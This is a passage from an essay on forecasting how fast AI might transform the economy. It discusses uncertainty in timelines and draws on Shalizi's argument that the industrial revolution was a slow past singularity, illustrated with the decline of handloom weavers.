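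Greater uncertainty also raises the probability that a confident gradualist should assign to early change. Suppose someone's best guess is that AI will take 30 years to transform the economy, with an 80 per cent chance that it will take between 20 and 45. If the probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a transformation within ten years is about one in 4,000. Suppose this person then becomes less certain because of the history of unforeseen inventions, and keeps 30 years as a best guess but widens the 80 per cent range to between 10 and 90 years. The chance of a transformation within ten years rises to one in ten, as does the chance that it takes more than 90.

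A sceptic still has an advantage when arguing against one detailed scenario. "AI will do most office work by 2030" names one outcome and a date, while its denial covers every other outcome, so without further evidence the denial is more likely to be true. The advantage is much smaller for someone who claims that no radical change of any kind is coming, because that claim rules out many possibilities.

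### A transformation that took more than a century

Change can be both radical and slow, as it was in the industrial revolution. The statistician Cosma Shalizi made this point in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short post he introduces as a "semi-crank pet notion". He argues that the singularity science fiction places in the future has already happened. In his view, it was the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and it was over by the end of 1918.

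Shalizi finds each of the usual signs of a singularity in the past. Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses couldn't extrapolate. Ways of living and thinking changed beyond recognition, and distance no longer mattered as it once had. He also finds vast inhuman intelligences, or something close to them, in markets and bureaucracies, which process information on an enormous scale, keep expanding, and operate largely regardless of the people inside them.

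The post is a provocation with no data, but other work supports its central comparison. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date Britain's industrial revolution from the mid-eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century, and argue that no single later technology, including electricity, has changed human life as much. They give nuclear weapons as an example of a narrower change, one that transformed war and diplomacy but not the whole economy. So Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity, disagree with those who compare it with the industrial revolution about how large AI's effects will eventually be, as well as how quickly they will come.

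Makrehchi finds no true singularity in history. He doesn't count this period as one because change came in waves, and politics and resources kept it within limits. He and Shalizi differ mainly over the meaning of "singularity", which Makrehchi reserves for a change that escapes all control and Shalizi applies to one that leaves the world unrecognisable. Shalizi's end date is harder to defend, since the great surge in American factories began only in 1919.

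If Shalizi is even roughly right, people who expect slow change may be correct about the pace and still have no reason to be calm. A change that takes a century to spread through a whole economy can be sudden for the people whose work it replaces. Britain had about 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in 1830, decades after the first power looms, and about 43,000 by 1850.
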